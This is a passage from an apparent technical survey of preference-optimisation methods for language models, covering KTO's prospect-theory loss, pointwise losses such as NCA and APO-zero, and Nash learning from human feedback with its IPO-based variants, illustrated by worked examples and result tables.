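The loop can oscillate instead when preferences are cyclic. Suppose response A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 80 per cent of the time. If the reference model is fixed and uniform and all samples come from the current policy, their condition implies that the loop oscillates when beta is below about 0.17.

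To test these predictions, Chen and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings on several qualities, to build preference tables that each compare four responses. They obtained 4,924 tables with a strong ranking and 118 with cycles. As they weakened the regularisation or let the reference model follow the policy more closely, the policies for ranked tables became more concentrated and those for cyclic tables oscillated more widely. They applied the exact formula for the IPO optimum 3,000 times per table. A language model trained for a few rounds, with a limited number of gradient updates in each, would concentrate or oscillate less.

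## How does the loss of Ethayarajh and colleagues learn without pairs?

DPO and IPO both need two responses to the same prompt and a judgement of which is better. Much of the feedback developers can collect is simpler, such as whether a user approves of an answer or whether a program passes its tests. In *KTO*, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) proposed Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, which trains on single responses labelled desirable or undesirable. Because KTO has no second response, it compares each response with a baseline, an estimate of how far the policy as a whole has moved from the reference model.

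### Prospect theory

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed prospect theory to explain why people who face uncertain outcomes don't simply maximise expected value. The theory treats each outcome z as a gain or a loss from a reference point z0, such as the money a person already has. From experiments with monetary gambles, Tversky and Kahneman proposed in 1992 that the perceived value of an outcome is

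(z − z0)^0.88 for a gain, and −2.25 × (z0 − z)^0.88 for a loss

The two numbers are medians across the people they tested. The exponent produces diminishing sensitivity, so a gain of $200 is worth only 1.84 times as much as a gain of $100. The factor 2.25 expresses loss aversion. Someone who could lose $100 on a coin toss would need a possible win of about $250 before the bet seemed worth taking.

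The full theory also adjusts probabilities, because people overestimate the chance of rare events. Ethayarajh and colleagues leave this part out, since someone who reads a model's answer never sees the probabilities of the other answers.

### Human-aware losses

Existing losses already have some of these features, and Ethayarajh and colleagues define a class for those that do, which they call human-aware losses (HALOs). A loss belongs to the class if one can write it as the average over the data of

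a × v(r − E_Q[r]) + constant

Here r is the log-ratio of a response times a positive factor. The reference point, E_Q[r], is the average of r over a distribution Q of responses. The value function v must never decrease, and a is any nonzero number. Only Q may depend on the policy or the reference model.

DPO fits this form if Q puts all its weight on the dispreferred response. If beta is the factor, v is the log-sigmoid, and a = −1, the expression becomes −log sigmoid(beta × h). The dispreferred response is then the reference point, and the preferred one counts as a gain or a loss relative to it. The same construction doesn't work for IPO, because its squared loss falls and then rises as the margin grows.

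SLiC, the margin loss that slightly preceded DPO, is not a human-aware loss. When the policy equals the reference model, every r is zero, so a human-aware loss must have the same value whatever that model is. For DPO, this value is log 2. SLiC's main term uses the policy's log-probabilities without subtracting the reference model's, so its starting value depends on the model. With δ = 1, it starts at 3 for the running pair, but it would start at 0 if the model's log-probability for the preferred response were already at least 1 higher than for the rejected one.

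Ethayarajh and colleagues tested whether it matters that a loss is human-aware. They trained Pythia models of 1.4 to 12 billion parameters and Llama models of 7, 13 and 30 billion on a mixture of three preference datasets. They compared two human-aware losses (DPO and an offline version of PPO) with SLiC and conditional fine-tuning, in which the model learns to write good or bad answers after a matching control token. They used GPT-4 to compare the models' answers with the targets for supervised fine-tuning.

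The human-aware losses did at least as well at every model size, but the gap was statistically significant only at 13 billion parameters and above. The experiment compared two methods on each side, and they differed in many other ways, so it can't show that the definition itself explains the gap. Ethayarajh and colleagues don't claim that human-aware losses are better in general.

KTO grew out of a result with an offline version of PPO. This version used no learned rewards, only +1 for every preferred response and −1 for every dispreferred one, yet it performed as well as DPO on every model except the largest Llama. This suggested that labeling each response good or bad might be enough if the loss had the right form.

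### Building the KTO loss

KTO keeps the general shape of the Kahneman-Tversky value function but changes the formula. The exponent makes optimisation numerically unstable, so the sigmoid replaces it. The sigmoid also flattens out in both directions from the reference point. The outcome is now the log-ratio s of a response, and beta sets how quickly the value levels off. Two weights, λ_D for desirable and λ_U for undesirable responses, replace the loss-aversion factor. The loss for one response is

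λ_D × [1 − sigmoid(beta × (s − z0))] if it is desirable

λ_U × [1 − sigmoid(beta × (z0 − s))] if it is undesirable

Training therefore pushes desirable responses above the baseline z0 and undesirable ones below it.

Take the running pair as two separate records, with both weights at 1, beta at 0.1 and a baseline of 1.

| | Preferred response | Dispreferred response |
|---|---|---|
| Label | desirable | undesirable |
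| Log-ratio s | +2 | −4 |
| Position relative to z0 = 1 | 1 above | 5 below |
| Value | sigmoid(0.1) = 0.525 | sigmoid(0.5) = 0.622 |
| KTO loss | 0.475 | 0.378 |

Both losses were 0.5 at the start of training, when the log-ratios and the baseline were zero.

Because KTO scores each response separately, its loss can change when the DPO loss does not. For example, if the policy's log-probabilities for both responses fall by 8 and the baseline stays at 1, the KTO losses become 0.668 and 0.214, and their sum rises from 0.853 to 0.882.

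In principle, the baseline is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model, which is the average log-ratio of responses sampled from the policy. KTO therefore compares a response's log-ratio with this average, whereas DPO compares it with the log-ratio of one other response.

Sampling from the policy during training would be slow, so Ethayarajh and colleagues estimate the baseline from the data. Within each small batch, the program matches every prompt with the response to the next prompt and averages the log-ratios of these mismatched pairs. If the average is negative, the program uses zero, because a KL divergence can't be negative. Mismatched log-ratios of 3, −1, 2 and 0, for example, give a baseline of 1.

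The program does not use the correctly matched responses because many were put in the dataset for being especially good or bad, which makes their log-ratios unusually large. The estimate is still biased, as Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge, because the policy would not answer a question about tax law with, say, a recipe. They argue that people's reference points are biased too, since people judge by whichever examples come to mind. If the policy has already had supervised fine-tuning on the desirable responses, the estimate soon falls close to zero, and developers can fix z0 at zero to save the extra computation.

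No gradient flows through the baseline. Ethayarajh and colleagues explain its role by imagining a policy that raises the log-ratio of a desirable response in a crude way. The KL divergence rises too, so the loss does not improve, and the model has to learn what exactly makes the response desirable. This explanation fits the value of the loss better than it fits the training signal. For each response, the gradient of the log-probability has the factor

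λ × beta × sigmoid(beta × z) × [1 − sigmoid(beta × z)], where z = s − z0

and this factor is largest at z = 0. If s and z0 rise together from there, the response keeps pulling at full strength, and nothing in the loss pushes z0 down directly. The baseline determines which examples count most. The model learns to discriminate because desirable and undesirable responses pull in opposite directions.

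### Weights and unbalanced data

Prospect theory gives more weight to outcomes below the reference point, whereas KTO gives one weight to examples labeled desirable and another to those labeled undesirable, whether the log-ratio is above or below the reference point. Both weights are 1 by default, so the standard loss has no loss aversion, even though it is named after Kahneman and Tversky.

The weights matter most when one label is much more common than the other. With n_D desirable and n_U undesirable examples, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing them so that

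(λ_D × n_D) / (λ_U × n_U) lies between 1 and 1.5

With one desirable example for every ten undesirable ones, this means setting λ_U = 1 and λ_D between 10 and 15. They found the interval by experiment. It gives the desirable examples equal or greater total weight, which is the reverse of loss aversion. They suggest that most benchmarks depend more on producing good answers than on avoiding bad ones, and that undesirable examples should have the greater total weight for tasks such as preventing toxic output.

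Developers can also convert ratings and preference pairs into labels. For ratings, they pick a threshold, and they can give extreme ratings larger weights. They split each preference pair into two records, marking the preferred response desirable and the other undesirable. Ethayarajh and colleagues call this labeling naive, since the preferred response may only be the better of two bad ones, but they use it in most of their experiments.

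### The original experiments

Ethayarajh and colleagues repeated their Pythia and Llama comparison with KTO. After supervised fine-tuning, KTO performed about as well as DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. Without that step, KTO beat DPO on all three Llama models, significantly at 7 and 30 billion parameters, but not on the Pythia models. DPO without fine-tuning produced much longer answers, some of which contained whole invented conversations, while KTO kept the length roughly constant. On the two larger Llama models, KTO alone was competitive with fine-tuning followed by KTO.

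The largest gains came when training started from a different model, the fine-tuned version of Mistral 7B from which Zephyr-β was trained. Each method was trained for one pass over UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses that GPT-4 had rated. The table gives scores on grade-school mathematics (GSM8K), difficult reasoning tasks (BBH), general knowledge (MMLU) and multilingual question answering (TydiQA), and a win rate with GPT-4 as judge (AlpacaEval 2).

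| Training | GSM8K | BBH | MMLU | TydiQA | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 39.0 | 46.3 | 57.2 | 36.3 | 6.4 |
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 | 58.2 | 36.5 | 7.8 |
| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 | 58.6 | 31.2 | 12.5 |
| KTO, one response per prompt | 50.0 | 49.9 | 58.0 | 37.7 | 11.6 |
| KTO, baseline fixed at zero | 49.5 | 49.0 | 58.5 | 29.0 | 12.1 |
| KTO, log-sigmoid value function | 42.5 | 43.2 | 58.3 | 36.6 | 7.4 |
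| KTO, linear value function | 42.0 | 6.1 | 57.3 | 33.6 | 10.3 |

KTO beat DPO by 13.5 points in mathematics but scored 5 points lower on TydiQA, a result that appears only in the appendix. All the GSM8K scores in this experiment are multiples of half a point, as they would be with a sample of 200 questions. If that was the sample size, each score has a standard error of about 3.5 points. Chance could then easily explain the 4-point drop from removing the baseline, but it would still be an unlikely explanation for the lead over DPO.

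The log-sigmoid variant uses DPO's value function but keeps KTO's single labels and baseline, and it scores within 3 points of DPO on every benchmark in the table. Most of KTO's advantage in this experiment therefore seems to come from the shape of its value function, not from doing without pairs. The linear variant has no diminishing sensitivity, and its BBH score drops sharply.

KTO's labels in these runs still came from preference pairs, so Ethayarajh and colleagues tested whether KTO benefited from the pairing. They discarded growing shares of the desirable examples before training Llama 7B. With 90 per cent discarded, most of the undesirable responses no longer had their preferred counterparts, but KTO with λ_U at 1 and λ_D at 13.33 still outperformed DPO trained on the full dataset.

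In another test they used KTO to train Mistral 7B on OpenAssistant, a dataset of human conversations, and kept only one response per prompt, which cut the training data by 72 per cent. GPT-4 preferred this model's answers to the dataset's own in 63.1 per cent of cases, compared with 65.2 for KTO on all responses and 60.0 for DPO. The 90 per cent confidence intervals extend about 3.6 points either way, so all three overlap. The gap between KTO on all responses and DPO was wider among human judges, who preferred KTO's answers to the dataset's in 72.9 per cent of 214 comparisons and DPO's in 62.1 per cent, a statistically significant difference.

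Most of these experiments used DPO's standard learning rate for every method. Ethayarajh and colleagues find that KTO usually works best at 2 to 10 times DPO's best rate, so this choice probably didn't favour KTO. But experiments with shared settings can't show how the two losses compare when developers tune each one.

### Results from other groups

Later comparisons are more mixed. Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*, report results for the same kind of Mistral model on UltraFeedback. On MT-bench, a conversation test judged by GPT-4, KTO scores 7.12 and DPO scores 7.34. On the first version of AlpacaEval, KTO leads 91.9 to 90.6.

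D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with several losses on four datasets. Their study isn't fully independent, because Winnie Xu and Douwe Kiela also worked on KTO. In one dataset, models weaker than Llama 3 had written most of the preferred responses. Averaged over 18 passes through the data, the score on MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers, fell by 2.7 points with KTO and by 0.7 with DPO. With another dataset, in which GPT-4 had improved Llama's own answers, the average score rose by 1.5 points with KTO and fell by 1.7 with DPO. The two losses ranked in the same order on a later version of the benchmark for both datasets. However, KTO's best single pass scored higher than DPO's on both datasets.

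Noise in the labels may also matter. *SeaPO* (2025), which proposes building preference data by injecting errors into responses, found DPO more susceptible to pairs in which both answers may be correct. On the original data, DPO's results fluctuated slightly, while KTO improved them modestly. With the injected errors, DPO gained almost 4 points and KTO did even better.

Developers have since applied KTO in settings where pairs are hard to obtain. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) builds on it to train code models with binary labels obtained by running programs. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) adapts it to diffusion language models, which refine many tokens in parallel instead of generating them from left to right.

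### Why KTO might do better on the same data

Separate labels contain less information than the pairs they came from, so Ethayarajh and colleagues were surprised that KTO could match or beat DPO on such data. They offer theoretical explanations and have revised the proofs in the current version of the paper.

One explanation is that KTO ignores very easy and very hard examples. The gradient factor tends to zero as a response's log-ratio moves far from the baseline in either direction, so the example has little effect on the update, provided that the gradient of the response's log-probability stays bounded. For a desirable response with a log-ratio of −60, a baseline of 1 and beta = 0.1, the factor is about 0.0002, less than 1 per cent of its maximum of 0.025. By contrast, DPO with the same beta gives a pair with a margin of −61 a weight of 0.0998, almost the maximum of 0.1.

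KTO avoids learning from a mistake if the response is mislabelled, but if the label is right, it fails to learn from a difficult example. Ethayarajh and colleagues admit that this can make KTO underfit complex preferences, and they recommend a smaller beta and more passes through the data. At beta = 0.01, the same response would pull at 91 per cent of the maximum strength.

But KTO cannot distinguish a wrong label from a hard example. Every log-ratio starts at zero, so all examples with the same weight begin with nearly their full influence on training. A mislabelled response loses that influence only after training on other examples has pushed its log-ratio far in the direction opposite to its label.

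When judges disagree about which response is better, DPO's optimal policy can keep a reference model's preference for the worse one, as Yang and colleagues also pointed out. In the running pair at beta = 0.5, this happens even when 70 per cent of judges prefer y_w. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that if the prompt has only two possible responses, a KTO update with equal weights raises the probability of the majority's choice relative to the other.

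The theorem compares the end of DPO training with one step of KTO. DPO's first step from the reference model also favours the majority. Continuing the KTO updates has its own drawback, because they favour the majority's choice at every probability ratio and so have no finite stopping point. With a majority of only 51 per cent, the updates are 2 per cent as strong as with unanimous judges, but they never reverse. DPO's best margin for the same majority would be 0.08. Ethayarajh and colleagues note that always favouring the majority conflicts with many theories of fairness.

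Ethayarajh and colleagues also prove that preferences don't reveal how much people value each response. Adding the same constant to all the rewards for a prompt doesn't affect DPO, but it does change the values sigmoid(beta × (r − z0)) if z0 stays fixed. They suggest that this may help explain KTO's larger lead with human judges. Keeping z0 fixed is a strong condition, though. If the reference point z0 is an average reward, as in their definition of a human-aware loss, it shifts by the same constant and the values stay the same.

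Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend KTO for binary feedback, especially when it is unbalanced, and expect DPO to work better on preference pairs with little noise and few contradictions.

### Two other pointwise losses: NCA and APO-zero

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, distinguish pairwise losses such as DPO, which depend only on the difference between two scores, from pointwise losses, which score each response separately. None of the methods they tuned clearly beat DPO. Those methods included the pointwise losses NCA and APO-zero, but not KTO, which is also pointwise. NCA and APO-zero normally train on pairs, and neither estimates a baseline as KTO does.

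Noise contrastive alignment (NCA), the method of Chen and colleagues (2024), trains the model by classifying whether a response came from the optimal policy or from the reference model. If u_w and u_l are the implicit rewards of the preferred and dispreferred responses, the loss for a pair is −log sigmoid(u_w) − ½ log sigmoid(−u_w) − ½ log sigmoid(−u_l). The first two terms pull u_w in opposite directions and balance at u_w = log 2. *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (2026) also points out this finite optimum. At beta = 0.1 it is a log-ratio of 6.9, which makes the response 1,024 times as likely as under the reference model. The preferred response in the running pair has a log-ratio of only +2, so NCA keeps raising it, while the last term pushes the dispreferred one down without limit. On reasoning, coding and mathematics tasks, NCA raised the average score of a Mistral 7B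 model from 24.5 to 35.7, compared with 25.5 for DPO. On the larger Mixtral 8×7B, NCA raised the average from 56.3 to 57.9, while DPO lowered it to 50.1.

APO-zero, a form of anchored preference optimisation from D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, has the loss −sigmoid(u_w) + sigmoid(u_l). Apart from a constant, this is the sum of the two KTO losses with equal weights and the baseline fixed at zero, so APO-zero raises the preferred response above its probability under the reference model and lowers the dispreferred response below its own. They stress that whether a response is desirable depends on the model, because an answer that would improve a weak model can make a strong one worse. For strong models they propose a second loss, APO-down, which lowers both responses but the dispreferred one more. The results on MixEval-Hard mostly fit this reasoning. When the preferred responses were answers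 improved by GPT-4, APO-zero raised the average score by 2.9 points and APO-down lowered it by 5.2. When they came mostly from weaker models, APO-zero lowered the average by 2.0 and APO-down raised it by 0.6. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues also compared KTO with a version of APO-zero for single responses. Each did better on two of the four datasets, but KTO, which has to estimate its baseline, took 40 to 54 per cent longer to train.

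## What did Munos and colleagues propose for preferences that form no ranking?

DPO's implicit rewards and IPO's average win rates both rank responses, so neither can represent preferences that run in a cycle. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos and colleagues replaced these scores with a game between two policies, each trained to produce the response that a judge prefers. The goal is a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. Their method uses reinforcement learning, but later work showed that IPO's squared loss can solve the same game if the policy trains on responses it generates itself.

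### What goes wrong in a cycle

The table covers a prompt with three possible responses and shows how often the response in each row beats the one in each column. The last column gives each response's average win rate against a response sampled uniformly from all three, including itself, which it beats half the time.

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 90% | 40% | 60% |
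| B | 10% | 50% | 90% | 50% |
| C | 60% | 10% | 50% | 40% |

DPO and IPO both rank responses by these averages, so they favour A most and C least. DPO's best-fitting rewards are about 0.42, 0 and −0.42, which imply that A beats C 70 per cent of the time, but A actually loses to C 60 per cent of the time.

Average win rates hide a large part of the preferences. A's win rate against B is 40 points above 50 per cent, B's against C is also 40 points above, and C's against A is 10 points above. These margins are the sum of a ranking, in which A is 10 points above B and B is 10 above C, and a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A by 30 points each. Averaging the win rates cancels out the cycle and leaves only the ranking.

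Sampling can change the ranking, as in the earlier IPO example. A has a higher average win rate than C only if B makes up more than a ninth of the samples. Munos and colleagues prove that whenever preferences do not fit the Bradley-Terry model, the best-fitting rewards depend on the sampling distribution. A preference model takes both responses as input and predicts the probability that the first one wins. With enough data and capacity, it avoids this problem.

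Cycles can appear even when every judge is consistent. Suppose one person ranks the responses C > A > B, another B > C > A, and a third A > B > C. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. This is the Condorcet paradox of voting theory, and Munos and colleagues use a version of it. The cycle in the table is too strong to arise this way. A consistent ranking can agree with at most two of the three preferences, so if every judge were consistent, the three percentages could add up to at most 200. They add up to 240, so at least 40 per cent of the judges would have to hold cyclic preferences themselves.

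### Nash equilibrium

In the game, two players each submit a response, and the judge picks one. A player's strategy is a policy, which assigns a probability to each response. Each player's payoff is the probability of winning, so the two payoffs add up to 1. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

In rock-paper-scissors, someone who always plays rock loses to paper, but someone who plays each option a third of the time wins as often as they lose against any opponent. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 guarantees that a game like this has an equilibrium. Because the rules are the same for both players, both can use the same equilibrium policy, which wins at least half the time against every rival.

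The equilibrium for A, B and C is the set of probabilities a, b and c at which every response wins half the time. A's gain over B must cancel its loss to C, so 0.4 × b = 0.1 × c, and c is four times b. B's loss to A must cancel its gain over C, so a = c. The equilibrium probabilities are therefore 4/9 for A, 1/9 for B and 4/9 for C. C is as common as A despite its low average win rate because it beats A and is rarely compared with B.

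If one response beats all the others, the equilibrium puts all its probability on that response. When the equilibrium mixes responses, the probabilities can be unintuitive. B's share is small because A and C are closely matched, and it would grow if C beat A more often.

### The regularised game

Munos and colleagues keep RLHF's penalty for moving away from the reference model. If π and π' are the two policies, the first player's payoff is

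P(π beats π') − beta × KL(π ‖ π_ref) + beta × KL(π' ‖ π_ref)

The second player has the mirror image of this payoff, so each pays for its own divergence and profits from the other's. The regularised game has exactly one equilibrium, which satisfies

π(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(P(y beats π)/beta) / Z

This is the formula for IPO's optimum, except that the rival is now the policy itself instead of the fixed distribution mu. Because the policy appears on both sides, you can't find it just by calculating the right-hand side. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) points out that economists call this solution a quantal response equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, players choose better options more often but don't always choose the best one.

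The next table compares the exact solutions for the example, with a uniform reference model. The DPO and IPO solutions also assume uniform samples. The first three rows use beta = 0.1.

| | A | B | C | Best single response against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO optimum | 98.5% | 1.5% | 0.02% | C, wins 59% |
| IPO optimum | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% | A, wins 59% |
| Regularised equilibrium | 51.7% | 16.5% | 31.8% | A, wins 53% |
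| Equilibrium without regularisation | 44.4% | 11.1% | 44.4% | none above 50% |

Repeating IPO in rounds, with the latest policy as the rival each time, fails to reach the equilibrium in the example at beta = 0.1. The first round puts 67 per cent on A and the second 75 per cent on A, but the third puts 64 per cent on C, the fourth 68 per cent on B and the fifth 89 per cent on A. Each round's policy fully exploits the previous one and can then be exploited itself. Chen and colleagues analysed this oscillation for IPO.

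### The Nash-MD algorithm

Nash-MD, where MD stands for mirror descent, takes smaller steps against a more cautious opponent. The opponent is a geometric mixture of the current policy π_t and the reference model:

mix_t(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1 − η_t × beta) × π_ref(y)^(η_t × beta)

Here η_t is the learning rate, and ∝ means that the right-hand side still has to be scaled to sum to one. A geometric mixture averages log-probabilities, so a response is common in it only if neither model considers it very unlikely. The next policy reweights the mixture according to how well each response does against it:

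π_(t+1)(y) ∝ mix_t(y) × exp(η_t × P(y beats mix_t))

Munos and colleagues prove that with η_t = 2/(beta × (t + 2)), the policy after T steps satisfies

KL(π_eq ‖ π_T) ≤ 8 / (beta² × (T + 1))

where π_eq is the equilibrium of the regularised game. The distance to the equilibrium therefore shrinks at least as fast as 1/T.

With this schedule, the reference model's weight in the mixture starts at 1 and falls towards 0, so the first opponent is the reference model alone. The first step gives exactly IPO's optimum for responses sampled from the reference model, which in the example is 67 per cent on A, 24 on B and 9 on C. After five steps the policy puts 65 per cent on A, 10 on B and 25 on C, and it continues towards the equilibrium in the table.

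The guarantee covers the last policy, whereas many older methods only guarantee that the average of all past policies converges. Using that average would mean storing and sampling from hundreds of old language models, which would be impractical. Unlike the bound for a related algorithm called MTPO, this bound also doesn't depend on the smallest probability in the reference model, which can be extremely small for language models.

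The theorem assumes exact preference probabilities and a tabular policy, which can set each response's probability separately. The bound is also loose. After five steps on the example, it allows a KL divergence of 133, but the actual value is about 0.04. At beta = 0.008, the value used in the paper's language-model experiments, the bound falls to 1 only after about 125,000 steps.

### Training a language model with it

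The deep-learning version, Nash-MD-PG, is a policy-gradient method, that is, a form of reinforcement learning. It needs a preference model and new responses at every step, so it is not a contrastive loss that developers can run on a fixed dataset. The policy writes a response y, the mixture writes a rival y', and the preference model estimates the probability that y wins. Training then moves the policy along

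gradient of log π(y) × [P(y beats y') − ½ − beta × log-ratio of y]

Suppose y has a log-ratio of +2, like the preferred response in the running pair, and the preference model gives it a 90 per cent chance of beating y'. At beta = 0.1, the bracket is then 0.2, and it would reach zero at a log-ratio of 4. Only y receives a gradient, since y' is used only for comparison.

This version takes one gradient step, whereas Nash-MD in theory solves for the next policy exactly. It also keeps the mixture weight, called alpha here, fixed instead of reducing it. Normalising a mixture over whole responses is infeasible, so this version mixes the two models one token at a time, which gives a somewhat different distribution.

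Munos and colleagues tested the method on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with summaries. They trained a preference model and a reward model, each with 3 billion parameters, on 92,820 human comparisons. The preference model agreed with held-out human ratings 78 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for the reward model. They then trained smaller policies for 10,000 steps and asked PaLM 2 Large, a much bigger language model, to compare 2,000 pairs of summaries for each pair of policies. These comparisons have a 95 per cent margin of error of at most 2.3 percentage points.

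| Alpha | Preferred to RLHF | Preferred to the SFT model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (self-play) | 48.9% | 98.3% |
| 0.125 | 59.8% | 98.2% |
| 0.25 | 51.9% | 98.9% |
| 0.375 | 56.1% | 98.7% |
| 0.5 | 50.1% | 98.5% |
| 0.625 | 43.6% | 98.2% |
| 0.75 | 28.4% | 96.5% |
| 1 (reference model only) | 14.8% | 94.3% |

A small share of the reference model in the opponent worked best, and the policy with alpha = 0.125 beat every other policy in the study. But the results don't change smoothly. The drop from 59.8 to 51.9 and the rise to 56.1 are larger than the judge's sampling error, so differences between training runs probably contributed.

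The last row is odd, because training against the SFT model alone should produce the policy that beats it most often. That policy scored 93.3 per cent against the SFT model on the regularised measure it was meant to maximise, while self-play scored 98.1, so training hadn't reached the optimum. One likely reason is that a policy that already wins nearly every comparison learns little from further ones. The advantage of mixed opponents in this experiment may therefore come more from a useful training signal than from equilibrium.

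The gains over RLHF were also smaller under the independent judge. The game's score uses the smaller preference model and includes the KL terms. By that score, the policy with alpha = 0.125 beat RLHF 76.9 to 23.1, and self-play beat it 74.1 to 25.9. Munos and colleagues did not claim that their method was better than RLHF, because the two methods relied on different learned models and a full comparison would need more tuning.

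### The bridge to IPO

In *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024) connected the game to IPO. Offline IPO finds the best regularised reply to a fixed opponent, the distribution mu that generated the dataset's responses. Online IPO keeps the squared loss, but the current policy generates both responses and a preference model labels them. The gradient ignores how changing the policy affects future samples.

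If training converges, the policy must be the best reply to its own responses, which is the equilibrium condition of the regularised game. Calandriello and colleagues also prove that the average gradient of online IPO points in the same direction as the gradient of self-play, the version of Nash-MD-PG with alpha = 0. Individual updates differ because IPO raises the probability of one response and lowers that of the other. Under certain conditions, this makes the gradient estimate less noisy.

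The result identifies where training can stop but doesn't prove that training gets there. It also applies only to the squared loss. For problems with two responses, Calandriello and colleagues show that online DPO and online IPO have different solutions unless judges are evenly split. If preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, the RLHF optimum is a solution of both online and offline DPO.

Their second method, IPO-MD, samples both responses from the mixture of policy and reference model and applies the same squared loss. It can stop at the same policies as Nash-MD-PG with the same alpha. At such a point, the mixture rather than the policy is the equilibrium of a game with stronger regularisation, beta/(1 − alpha). With beta = 0.1 and alpha = 0.25, for example, the mixture is the equilibrium of the game with beta = 0.133, and the policy is the best regularised reply to that mixture.

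Calandriello and colleagues compared these methods on summarisation, with a policy of 770 million parameters and a preference model of 3 billion. They also trained DPO and SLiC on fresh samples. They ran each method with three random seeds and used PaLM 2 to compare the summaries.

| | Against DPO | Against SLiC | Against Nash-MD-PG | Against RL with a reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online IPO | 60.8% | 60.8% | 62.1% | 79.1% |
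| IPO-MD | 60.0% | 59.4% | 60.8% | 77.8% |

Online IPO beat IPO-MD by 51.5 to 48.5, which is within the variation between seeds. The comparison with reinforcement learning favours the new methods, because Calandriello and colleagues fixed the RL baseline after a shorter search and chose every other method's best checkpoint by how well it did against that baseline. IPO-MD's 11-point lead over Nash-MD-PG is more informative. The two methods have the same solutions at equal alpha, so the game alone can't explain the gap, and the form of the gradient or the tuning must be responsible. Calandriello and colleagues interpret the results as evidence that online IPO and IPO-MD are closer to an equilibrium, but beating five rivals doesn't show that no policy could beat them.

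### Other losses and algorithms built on the game

Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPPO), by Wu and colleagues, turns the game into a regression. In each round the policy generates several responses to a prompt, and a preference model estimates how often each one beats the others. The loss is the squared difference between a response's log-ratio to the previous round's policy and η × (win rate − ½). At η = 10, a response that wins 80 per cent of the time has a target log-ratio of 3, which would make it about 20 times as likely. Like KTO, SPPO scores responses separately, but it does so on a graded scale. It has no lasting penalty for moving away from the original reference model, and its convergence guarantee applies to the average policy over the rounds.

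Direct Nash Optimization, by Rosset and colleagues, also works in rounds and uses win rates against the current policy as rewards. Its contrastive loss compares the difference between two responses' win rates with the margin between the responses. The practical version trains on pairs that GPT-4 judges to have a clear quality gap, using a loss like DPO's.

Iterative Nash Policy Optimization (INPO) keeps the policy near both the reference model and its own previous version. In *Towards General Preference Alignment*, Hu, Bai and colleagues (2026) describe INPO's loss as a regression towards a fixed margin, much like IPO's. They replace the regression with a logistic loss to train image generators and report better results than earlier preference methods. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) borrow IPO-MD's idea of sampling from a slower-moving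 policy to train an attacking and a defending model together.

Other recent work tries to reach the equilibrium faster or more reliably. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) adapts a classical method that takes a trial step, measures the gradient there and uses it for the actual step to dampen oscillation. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) builds on the proximal point method, which solves a series of regularised games and moves the reference policy after each one. In *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, Koriyama and Liang (2026) prove that a mirror-descent algorithm can converge exponentially fast, at a rate that depends only on the cyclic part of the preferences. However, choosing the right step size requires knowing how large that part is.

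### Is the game worth its cost?

Methods that play the game on fresh samples lose much of DPO's computational advantage. Calandriello and colleagues used 16 accelerator chips for online training and 8 for offline training, and reported about 24 hours per 20,000 steps for a model that is small by current standards. Nash-MD-PG and IPO-MD also run the reference model at every token to sample from the mixture. But developers can reuse a preference model from one round to the next and add new comparisons to it, whereas Munos and colleagues expect that a reward model would need complete retraining as the policy's responses change. Koriyama and Liang say that if the cyclic part is small, two exact updates capture most of its effect. The first recovers an RLHF solution based on average preferences, and the second corrects for the cycle.

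Whether the correction matters depends on how strong cycles are in real preferences. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that some reward function can agree with every majority choice if and only if the majority preferences contain no cycle. In their model, at least three judges each rank n responses at random, with better responses tending to rank higher. The probability of a cycle then approaches 1 exponentially fast as n grows, but they don't test this on human judges. The result also counts cycles among three terrible responses, which a trained policy would rarely write. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (2025) shows that the equilibrium without regularisation ignores such cycles because it uses only the Smith set, the smallest group of responses whose members each beat every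 response outside it.

Evidence from language-model judges suggests that many cycles are errors. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that GPT-4-Turbo made cyclic judgments, mostly when the compared models were close in quality, and that the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo made more of them. It attributes these cycles to biases that judges fall back on when they can't see a difference in quality. *ELSPR* (2025) filters out training data that leads to cycles and reports that the resulting judge agrees better with humans. In contrast, *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) hypothesises that judges rank general quality consistently but that stylistic qualities such as brevity can produce real cycles, and it models the two parts separately.

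The results of the TL;DR experiment contain a cycle. RLHF beat self-play, self-play beat a policy trained against an average of past versions, and that policy beat RLHF, each by about one point. All three margins are within the judge's sampling error, so the cycle may not be real. Even if it is, a game-theoretic method has a clear advantage only when cycles are strong, and in one this weak no policy could beat another by much.

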